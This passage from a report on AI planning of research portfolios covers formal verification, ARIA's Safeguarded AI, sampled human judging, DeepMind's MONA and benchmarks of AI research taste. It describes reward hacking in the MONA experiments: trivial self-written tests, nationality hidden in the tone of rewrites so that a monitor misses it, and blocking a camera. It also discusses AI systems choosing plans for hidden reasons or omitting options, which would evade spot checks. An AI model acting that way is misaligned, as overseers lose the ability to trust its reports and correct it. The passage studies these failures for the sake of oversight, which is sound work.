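Here m is the world model, φ is the specification, π is the plan and c is the certificate. As before, A is the attack on present encryption, C is the compiler, and ℓ is the chance that a secret leaks. In the encryption example, the planner had to know q, the chance that users adopt the migration software M too late. A world model can instead give a range for q. Suppose m only limits q to between 5 and 20 percent, and φ requires a plan to be worth at least 6 for every q in that range.

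| Plan | Value | Lowest value m allows |
|---|---|---|
| M, then A | 7 − 9q | 5.2 |
| M and C | 6 | 6 |
| M, with A held back until adoption | 7 − (3 + 6ℓ)q | 5.2 if a leak is certain, 6.4 if it is impossible |

The verifier accepts "M and C" and rejects "M, then A". It accepts the plan of holding A back only if m limits ℓ to 1/3 or less. So portfolio planning can become a formally specified task without anyone knowing q exactly. But if the committee that wrote φ had asked for 5 instead of 6, all three plans would have passed.

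When many plans pass, the AI system can choose among them for reasons of its own. If one in a thousand of the 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill ten slots from 100 tasks passed, the system's choice would carry about 56 bits of information. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system could then only give the right answer or decline, like the prover in Yudkowsky's dialogue. For a portfolio, people could ask for the plan with the highest value in m and break ties alphabetically. This would leave only one acceptable plan, but it requires a complete ranking of outcomes, which is far harder to write than a list of outcomes to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer specifications that a plan can satisfy completely, so that the system has no reason to keep optimizing.

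### Who chooses the model?

Someone still has to choose m and φ. A committee could make that choice a formally specified task too, but checking the result would require a specification of what makes a world model and priorities good, and someone would have to choose that specification. The regress ends only when people accept one of these choices on their own judgment. Soares met the same difficulty when he listed what a world-saving theorem would have to describe.

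This objection means that people cannot hand all of portfolio planning over to machines. They may still be able to hand over most of it, because one model and one specification could serve for thousands of plans. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a formal model at least lets people examine those beliefs.

How much work this saves depends on how long a model lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for a model that may fail. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

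(1 − ε)ⁿ

With monthly steps and ε at 1 percent, this is about 0.89 after one year and 0.34 after nine years, roughly the time left in Britain's timetable for changing its encryption.

The usual remedy is to monitor the system while it runs and switch to a cautious backup when observations stop matching the model. Ammann's reply describes a version in which the verifier needs to show only that the backup could still recover after the next step or two. That suits a power grid, but it suits a portfolio less well because no backup can retract a published attack. Monitoring also works only if the mismatch can be observed. In November 2026, a planner whose model treated existing encryption as secure would have seen nothing wrong, because the companies that had found the flaws were keeping them secret.

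### Dickson's critique

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can build world models good enough for strong guarantees. Proofs are about symbols, and engineers have never proved that a physical machine will behave well in the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal bugs, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure. Perfect software would therefore reduce the chance of failure only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

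The systems that matter for AI safety are harder to model than a lander. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 the leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data is missing too. A Google project that took years had mapped about a millionth of a human brain. Dickson's example of a chatbot answer is closer to portfolio planning. Nobody can tell beforehand whether the answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, or where a published algorithm will be used, so a modeller of either can't even tell which people to include.

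Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models. Events in 2026 have fit that expectation so far. AI systems can now write proofs millions of lines long, but modeling how fast hospitals replace their computers requires information that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not contain.

Defenders of the programme think Dickson attacks a stronger claim than the programme makes. Martinez Suñe points out that the 2024 paper allows specifications that limit the probability of harm, so it doesn't require a failure rate of zero. Ammann adds that a model can be vague as long as it is *sound*, meaning that every claim in it is true. A model containing only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a proof about overheating. To show that a virus can't infect people, one could check each of its proteins against those on the surface of human cells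 to see whether any would let it in, without simulating a body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann accepts.

A planner could be cautious in the same way, with a rule against releasing any attack on an encryption scheme that people still use. A machine could apply this rule using a list of schemes in use, without forecasting q. The rule would have allowed Anthropic's attack on HAWK, which was not yet in use, but if it defined "attack" broadly, it would probably have blocked the harmless lattice papers. Rules this easy to apply can prevent some of the worst choices but give little help in finding the best ones.

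In the reply, Ammann also concedes that guaranteed safe AI works best where the science is solid and the dynamics are not chaotic, and that it works poorly where results depend on what particular people do, unless their actions average out. Ammann still counts research and development among the suitable uses. These statements can both be right. Thousands of hospitals' decisions about when to update their software may average out well enough to give a usable range for q, but a single rival laboratory's decision about whether to publish does not.

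Critics also ask how much AI could do if it were limited to formally checkable tasks. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* wanted an estimate of the share of valuable work that such tasks could cover. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, broadly favours using AI to write verified software but does not think it is a competitive alternative to generally capable AI.

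### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's research agency ARIA set out to test these ideas with its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a verifying "gatekeeper", and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only in this way.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then its director, explained that it had cancelled a competition for a team to train specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities the programme had meant to pay for. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into mathematical tools. Dalrymple later became technical adviser and Ammann took over as director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, says the programme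 also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and one early candidate was a formally verified firewall.

Portfolio planning is marginal to this work. The thesis includes "R&D planning and roadmapping" in a long list of systems that the tools might one day model. But the programme does fund research on the inputs that the regress objection leaves to people. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. One strand of the programme therefore looks for ways to help people state goals they can't easily put into words and to find the hidden assumptions in a specification. Another studies how groups with different attitudes to risk could negotiate a shared specification. Ammann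 leaves open how useful AI systems would be to the programme if they turn out to be less reliable or less well aligned than today's.

### Judging a random sample

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2025 that people judge a small random sample of decisions while competing AI systems predict the rest. Deep Funding, a scheme for paying the developers of open-source software, applies this idea. It starts with a map of which programs depend on which others. The AI systems assign a weight to every link, human jurors check a random sample of links, and the systems that best match the jurors determine how the money is divided.

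The questions are deliberately small. Buterin's reason, as summarised by the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, is that people say they would pay $80 to save some birds whether there are 2,000 or 200,000, but do better with local questions. Examples are how much of one program's credit belongs to another, or which of two programs contributed more to a third. The map combines the answers. If a library deserves 40 percent of the credit for an application, and a smaller library deserves 25 percent of the credit for that library, then the smaller library receives $10 of every $100 the application earns. Errors combine too, so if five links in a row are each 20 percent too high, the final share is about two and a half times what it should be.

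Jurors can usually tell good predictors from bad ones by checking only a sample of decisions. Suppose one AI system agrees with the jurors on 80 percent of comparisons and another on 75 percent, and that they make their mistakes independently. After about 560 checks, the better system will be ahead roughly 98 percent of the time. The jurors need the same number of checks whether the portfolio contains 10,000 decisions or 10 million.

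Spot checks can easily miss rare dishonest answers, even on important decisions. Suppose an AI system answers honestly on all but five of 10,000 decisions, and jurors check 100 at random. They will miss all five about 95 percent of the time. In Deep Funding this would misdirect a little money. In a portfolio, one of the five might be the decision to publish A before M. Jurors could instead check the decisions with the highest stakes, but somebody would have to identify them, and an AI system that drew up the list could omit some.

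Local questions also work best when the value of several projects together is the sum of their separate values. If three security programs are harmless separately but dangerous together, no number of comparisons between pairs of them would reveal the danger.

Finally, Deep Funding divides credit for software that people already use, so jurors can look at what each program has contributed. But someone choosing tasks has to judge results that don't exist yet. Jurors would have to forecast adoption and misuse, and the AI systems would learn to predict those forecasts, including the errors that most jurors share. Jurors could judge better once the effects were known, but that might be years too late to help choose the next task.

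### Approval in place of outcomes

Google DeepMind's proposal changes how developers train the AI system that does the choosing. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and learns to repeat those that lead to high reward. *Reward hacking* means getting high reward in a way the designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) concerns hacks that people may not notice because they take several steps, none of which earns the reward by itself.

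An ordinary learner chooses each action to raise the sum of all rewards from then until the end. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, rewards each action only for

its immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The system gains nothing from preparing a hack whose reward comes several steps afterwards. It can still learn actions with long-term benefits, but only when the overseer can see why to expect those benefits.

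MONA can produce a system that performs better than its overseer. Suppose the approval equals the reward an expert could expect to collect after the action. The system can always choose the action the expert would take, so its choice can't be worse than the expert's at any step, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that its total expected reward can't be lower either. Ordinary training can do better still, because it can find plans that no expert understands. When AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, experts first thought its move 37 was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would be unlikely to find such a move.

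### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model turned a request in plain English into ten tests and then wrote a program to pass them, so it was writing part of its own specification. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on good-quality hidden tests. This held over ten runs of each method. The researchers had first told the model to be a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. According to their update, *MONA three month later*, the model in early versions of the experiment had so little tendency to cheat that both methods gave safe results.

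In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrite. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical figures, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA, the model ignored nationality and scored about as well as possible without it. This score was lower than with ordinary training, but people would want to accept the loss in this case.

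The third used a small grid on which a player pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game after one box, but a player who blocks the camera with one box can score with both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the rates from DeepMind's published data and adds a trial in which simple classifiers learned to give the approval:

| Training | Blocked the camera | Did the task as intended |
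|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence of safety, because a system that fails most of the time has little chance to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, versus about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. With more training, the system might have become competent or learned to cheat.

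A further test on loans is more worrying for anyone who wants to automate approval. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the decision maker finish the task and used its result as the approval, instead of having a model grade the rewritten application, and the hidden signals came back. Whenever approval depends on actual outcomes, the system again has an incentive to influence them.

### Using approval to choose tasks

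A developer could apply MONA to a system that proposes one task at a time. Once M is done, the overseer has to rate A against C, and A still deserves the higher rating only if q is below 1/9. Because MONA relies on people's forecasts, an overseer who underestimates q could train the system to propose A when C is better.

This way of training reduces one danger that critics without memory would miss, because it no longer gives the system a reason to propose two harmless security programs now so that a third will be valuable later. Overseers could still approve all three by accident, and a system that had picked up its own goal elsewhere might still arrange this deliberately. Within a single step, the system also has a reason to be persuasive, since its training rewards the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for people to evaluate. That is a severe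 limit for a portfolio, because the smallest sensible step may be a whole theorem.

The overseer can't fix bad forecasts simply by consulting better forecasters. Farquhar and colleagues first listed prediction markets, where people bet on future events, as one possible source of approval, but warned that traders might notice a hidden nationality and bet on a high score without explaining why. Their update rules out highly accurate predictors. A person choosing tasks wants the most accurate forecast, but MONA is safe only if the approval rests on reasons a trusted person can follow. Buterin's competing AI systems would raise the same problem if developers used them to supply the approval.

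### What people must know in advance

The methods ask for different kinds of knowledge:

| Method | What people supply | What machines do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal world model | a sound model of every effect that matters, and a rule for acceptable outcomes | search for plans and prove that they pass |
| Random sample | sensible verdicts on the sampled decisions | predict the verdict on every other decision |
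| Far-sighted approval | an opinion on the long-run value of each step in training | choose steps that would win approval |

A formal world model requires people to specify the most in advance, because an effect that its builders left out can't count against a plan. A machine that searches for the plan with the highest value is outcome-steering in the full sense, using a human-made model of the world and of people's values. People keep more of the steering if the machine only rejects plans that break a rule, since they then have to choose among the plans that pass.

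Jurors don't need a general theory of what they value. To predict their verdict on releasing an algorithm, an AI system has to learn what they know about banks and spies, and competition will reward the system that learns this best. The system thereby learns how the jurors steer outcomes, without anyone having written it down.

MONA lets people steer an AI for as long as people give the approval. In the three experiments, AI models graded the text and a formula supplied the approval on the grid, so no person gave it. If each approval took a minute, a single overseer would need more than eight working years to cover the million training steps for one box-pushing program. Developers will therefore want to train a second system to approve in the overseer's place, and that system will contain a copy of the overseer's forecasts and values. Heath's best attempt at such a copy, on a grid of 16 squares,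 got the intended result about one time in eight.

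## Who decides what to work on today, and how well AI does it

In MONA, Deep Funding and Drexler's menus, machines serve or imitate people, so all three depend on those people choosing well. AI companies now publish figures on how people and AI systems share such choices, and researchers have begun to test how well AI systems choose. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming and AI research.

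### Who decides in a coding session

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. A person describes what they want, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands before reporting back. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

An AI model read each transcript and listed every meaningful decision in it. It classed a decision as planning if it concerned what to do, which approach to take or what would count as finished. Decisions about which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run were classed as execution. The model then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

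The classifier gives every decision equal weight, so choosing between two products counts the same as choosing between two ways of testing one. When a user types "yes" to a plan Claude suggested, the transcript doesn't show whether the user thought about the plan or just wanted to move on, in which case the decision was really Claude's. Anthropic checked some of its other labels against automatic records, and more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as changing code did contain code changes. But no automatic record shows who made a decision, and the researchers warn that many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to settle the question.

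The study also leaves out non-interactive use, where the agent runs without a person to exchange messages with. Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity but doesn't give a figure. Suppose it made up a third of all sessions, and people made only 20 percent of the planning decisions in it. The overall share would then be

2/3 × 70 + 1/3 × 20 ≈ 53 percent

The true number could be higher or lower, since some people write a detailed plan before they leave an agent to work alone. The transcripts also miss most portfolio planning, because somebody has usually decided which projects deserve attention before a session starts. People's share of that planning may well be above 70 percent.

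Anthropic also found signs that how well people direct AI affects the results. A model rated how expert each user seemed at the task, and the researchers compared sessions with similar work of similar value. Novices reached a verified success, such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. The ratings come from the same transcripts as the results, so a smooth session may make its user look more expert. The researchers point out that the gap between novices and more expert users would shrink if models began to supply the judgment that users now bring.

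### Token counts are a weak measure of influence

The research group Epoch AI has sorted the work of AI research into six phases:

| Phase | Work it covers |
|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | code and datasets |
| Run | training, evaluation, hardware and serving models to users |
| Analyze | experiments, models, deployment and outside work |
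| Communicate | findings, feedback, status and decisions |

Portfolio planning falls mostly under "Decide". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) applies these categories to the tokens (short pieces of text that language models read and write) that OpenAI researchers' coding agents produced. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total.

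This would probably be true even if agents made all the decisions, because decisions take few words. Picking one problem from OpenAI's list of 4,000 takes a four-digit number, while a proof can run to millions of lines. Similarly, a chief executive writes very little of a company's text.

Agents can also influence decisions through the other phases. If an agent analyses an experiment and reports that the idea failed, researchers may drop the idea. The agent has then affected the portfolio, but its tokens count under "Analyze" rather than planning.

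OpenAI writes that its staff still choose the aims of its research, which findings and ideas deserve more work, and when to expand, stop or release a system. This is the company's own account, but outside evidence is consistent with it. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied agents inside four leading laboratories in February and March 2026. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

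Agents have become far more active since then. Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its human researchers. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The news site Infobae reports 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day in October. For a researcher who works five days a week, that is about eight agent workdays per day worked. OpenAI's counts of agents running at once include subagents, which other agents start. So agents already assign tasks to other agents, at least within jobs that a person has chosen.

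### Who had the ideas?

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often agents complete research tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

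OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The effect could be large. If researchers delegated only those two kinds of task, and monitoring made up 20 percent of the total, the overall success rate would be 36 percent. If monitoring rose to 60 percent, the success rate would rise to 57 percent without any improvement in the agents.

These rates measure how well agents carry out tasks that someone else chose. The update has better evidence on choosing, because OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two of its recent models came from. According to Infobae, researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, credited people with every central idea for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex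 with key insights, and another had the main idea but said it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

When an idea comes out of a long conversation, it is hard to say who had it, and people may remember their own part best. But the change between the two models is what one would expect if AI were starting to help choose the direction of the work as well as carry it out.

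OpenAI's researchers value AI agents more for carrying out research than for choosing its direction. Infobae describes a survey in which 27 of 28 would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's staff still think AI is worse than they are at choosing promising directions. One pre-training researcher agreed but had no confidence that the human advantage would last.

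### What Anthropic means by "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a way to track how much of the company's research is done by AI. It estimated that Claude "led" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

"Leads" has a narrow meaning here. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, called "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Only at AL5 would AI also identify the problem and decide what work to do. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

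At AL4, a person still supplies the task, so the 26 percent could rise to 100 while people chose every task. How much the person decides depends on how high-level the prompt is. AL4 could include both a request to fix a particular bug, where the person has made nearly all the choices, and a request to make training more efficient, which leaves the agent to choose many smaller tasks.

The method has other weak points. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how staff and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Claude was rating its own role. The sample also can't include most of the tasks that people considered and turned down, and turning tasks down is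 a large part of planning a portfolio.

### Picking the next step

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 picked a better step than the human researcher 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

News reports differ on what these percentages measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes them as the rate at which Claude "matched" the human's judgment at difficult junctures. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes them as how often Claude picked a better step when shown a session just before the researcher took a wrong turn. The second description makes more sense, because matching a researcher who was about to go wrong would be a failure.

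The choice of moments matters a great deal because the test has no data on decisions where the researcher chose well. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in ten, and Claude would do better at 64 percent of those, letting Claude decide would improve 6.4 percent of all decisions. But if Claude also chose worse at 10 percent of the decisions researchers got right, it would worsen 9 percent of all decisions. With gains and losses of equal size, the project would then be worse off overall. To break even, Claude would have to choose worse at no more than about 7 percent of the good decisions.

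It is still good evidence that Claude could help as a second opinion when a researcher suspects something is wrong. The improvement between the two models is also informative, if both were tested on the same moments.

A more demanding test gives people and models the same problem from the beginning. *TasteVal* (2026) has eight open-ended problems in AI research, each attempted by at least two human experts. A model has to design experiments and use the results to design more. A model that reaches the best expert's score with half as much compute for experiments gets a multiplier of 2. Between 2023 and December 2025, the leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5 months.

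At that rate, ten months would bring a tenfold improvement, though the interval runs from fourfold to almost sixtyfold. So recent models waste far fewer experiments on the way to a result. Their final scores, regardless of the computing used, improved much more slowly and did not speed up, doubling relative to the expert's every 14.6 months over the whole period.

### Ranking proposals

Choosing between proposals is harder to test, because nobody knows the right answer until someone has done the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers as the standard. An AI model wrote research proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

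Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other about which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. After discussion, they agreed 68 percent of the time, counting only strongly held opinions. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the proposals' scores differed by at least two points, and estimated human agreement on these pairs at 77 percent. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of them.

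That is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Someone guessing at random would get at least 55 right about 4 percent of the time. If ten models guessed independently, the best would do that well about 32 percent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that even the best model has any skill at this. Two other leading models that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance.

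Another hopeful result is that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69 percent of the time on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different research questions. Choosing between such proposals is closer to the choice a portfolio requires, such as between a compiler and an encryption attack. Other pairs contained two answers to the same question, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers the question in those cases.

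The human scores in this comparison also need some caution, because they are only researchers' forecasts of which proposal would turn out better. In work that Kanke reviews, Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts compare research ideas from people and from language models without knowing which was which. The experts rated the models' ideas as more novel, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. An AI system that agreed perfectly with the experts before the ideas were tried would have made the same mistake.

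Models predict success better when it is measured by a score on a known test. Kanke cites studies in which models predicted which of two published ideas would do better on a benchmark, which of two programs would score higher, and what result an experiment would give. *TastyBench* tested whether models could use summaries of papers to predict how fast the papers gain citations. Leading models were quite bad at this, but the test's creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of a project's worth.

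Kanke's own study used experimental results to evaluate AI models' choices. Six leading models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. The models ranked their experiments and predicted which would pass a threshold they had set. Other AI agents then ran the experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and three AI auditors judged the results.

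The agents came up with many good experiments. The auditors and other AI judges rated 194 of 415 as sound, valuable and new. But the agents were not very good at picking the best. Their top choice was the auditors' favourite in 38 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for a random pick from five. Taking the first experiment the agent wrote down would have done about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points (confidence interval −8 to 15).

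A likely reason, Kanke found, is that agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank them roughly in that order. Their top choices passed the threshold 47 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for their last choices. An agent that ranks this way puts safe, predictable work first, which could leave a portfolio with many modest proofs and few attempts at hard ones.

All the judges in this study were AI models, and Kanke had no human researchers to compare them with. The agents also knew that every experiment would run regardless of its rank, so they had little reason to rank carefully.

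### Do AI critics improve the choice?

The teams in Kanke's study are a small trial of something like Drexler's division of labour. In each team, two copies of a model proposed experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth made the final choice. Teams and single agents each produced sets of five experiments, and the teams' sets contained on average 0.71 more experiments that were sound, valuable and new. The confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 1.52, so the teams may have been no better. A team's set cost about $24, compared with $15 for a single agent's. The critic and the selector mostly made the tests stricter and the forecasts more modest, and had little effect on which questions the team asked.

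Drexler's proposal depends on variety, so using copies of one model is its weakest form. But different models also had similar preferences. For one of the seven papers, the four larger models wrote down the same experiment first, both alone and as teams. An agent's ranking agreed more closely with rankings by models from its own developer than with those by models from other developers. Using critics from several companies should therefore help, but they may still share many preferences.

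Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, found the same tendency in another setting. They built 80 pairs of possible next directions from 19 recent machine learning papers. They compared the models' choices with directions that human authors had written, changing the order of the options to catch models that simply picked the first. Where models' choices consistently differed from the human authors', several models often differed in the same way, and they tended to choose scaling up or generalising the existing work. Trehan and Chopra don't assume that the human authors were right. But if ten critics share a preference for scaling up, a person learns little more from consulting all ten than from consulting one.

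Critics also have to object to bad plans. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference, with the human reviewers' soundness scores as the standard. Kanke reports that the language models were strongly biased towards approval. A person relying on such critics would see fewer false alarms than in the earlier example of ten critics, but would also get fewer warnings about bad plans.

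### Setting a direction

An agent with an open question has to decide what to try, when to stop trying it and what would count as an answer. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this with "shadow evaluations". The researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the same questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't find the answers online. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

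The research team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon abandoned them because of results from poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats to their existing findings. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

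Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own research, and they recruited collaborators with other views. These collaborators disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had just got stuck on an early conclusion. A reader of the study commented that budgeting time and deciding when to stop depend partly on the software around a model, so better software might fix some of these failures without a better model.

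The original authors had given the agents a question. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives models less guidance, asking them to read a field's literature and propose what to study next. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals across four areas of AI research. The researchers measured how closely the proposals matched what people in each area went on to study in 2026.

The models fell well short of the human researchers. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. Two of the models finished training before 2026, so they couldn't have seen any of the papers used for comparison, yet they matched more of the human ideas than the newer models did.

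A low match could be a good sign if the models had noticed opportunities that people had missed. The researchers checked this by having experts rate proposals blind. The AI proposals were closest to the human papers in presentation and furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. These ratings are forecasts, like those in TASTE, so a few of the unusual ideas could still be excellent.

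### Why the results conflict

Someone who saw only TasteVal might conclude that AI will soon choose research better than people do. Someone who saw only the shadow evaluations might think this was a long way off. The tests give models different kinds of choice:

| Choice | What the model starts with | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Next step | a project under way, often with a measurable goal | a better step at 64 percent of moments before a human error; rapid gains in efficiency on TasteVal |
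| Ranking | a list of proposals | 60 percent agreement with experts on TASTE, against 77 percent for people; little better than writing order in Kanke's study |
| Direction | an open question or a whole field | two rejected papers; proposals weaker than human researchers' |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. In TasteVal, a model runs an experiment, sees the score and tries again, so it can recover from a bad choice with some extra computing. In Kanke's study, the agents had to rank their experiments before seeing any results. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could run experiments but had no score for whether a line of research was promising, so they had to judge that themselves, and did so badly.

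Like TASTE, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* is about AI safety. In it, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to propose and try out training methods to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery, that public tests can measure. The best methods significantly reduced the faults. So AI agents can find good methods when they can test which ones work, even though models can hardly tell good proposals from bad in advance.

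The standard of comparison also differs from test to test, so Anthropic's 64 percent and the 60 percent on TASTE are not directly comparable. Anthropic compared Claude with researchers who were about to make a mistake, while Baig and colleagues compared it with strong opinions that researchers had reached after discussion. An AI system could easily do better than researchers in the first situation and worse than them in the second.

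Newer agents may do better than those in the shadow evaluations, which date from July or earlier. But Kanke tested newer models in October and still found no evidence that their top choices beat the experiments they had written down first. The ranking tests are small, though, and could miss a modest gain.

### From AI research to verified artifacts

None of these studies asked an AI system to choose which theorems to prove or which programs to verify. The results apply best to narrow choices within one project, such as what order to prove a repository's 79 specifications in. This is a next-step problem with a measurable goal, and a proof checker gives more reliable feedback than most machine learning experiments. An agent also can't mistake a bad proof for a good one, the way the shadow agents mistook poor data for good data.

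Their habit of giving up early may carry over too. A failed proof attempt is weak evidence that no proof exists. In Vero, for example, a later run completed a repository that an earlier round had left unfinished. An agent that drops its most ambitious goals on the first day would miss such results.

Choosing between projects is different, because the value of a verified artifact often depends on who will adopt or misuse it. The choice between the encryption attack and the compiler depended on whether the chance of late adoption was above or below 11 percent. None of the tests measured this kind of forecasting. An AI system might be better at forecasting adoption than at judging research ideas, since there are many records of how slowly organisations update their software.

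Showing that it was good enough would be difficult. Kanke scored the agents' forecasts by the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability that an experiment will pass, and o is 1 if it passes and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always stating the usual pass rate, so they had real skill. But a forecaster who says 10 percent when the true chance is 12 percent loses, on average, only 0.02², or 0.0004. That error would be enough to reverse the choice between the attack and the compiler. In one of Kanke's comparisons of two sets of forecasts, with hundreds of experiments, the margin of error was about 0.015, nearly 40 times as large.

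The tests also treat proposals one at a time. They don't include tasks that are valuable only in a certain order, programs that are dangerous only in combination, or decisions about whether to publish a result. They measure how well a system chooses when it is presumably trying to choose well, so a system that left a good option off a menu for its own reasons could still score highly on all of them.

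Kanke suggests a study that would come closer to portfolio planning. An agent would divide a fixed research budget among its own experiments and revise the plan after the first results, and human researchers would do the same with an equal budget. Someone could run this study on verified software by giving agents and engineers the same list of unproved specifications. The checker would show how many each group had proved, and users could say in advance how much each proof would be worth to them.

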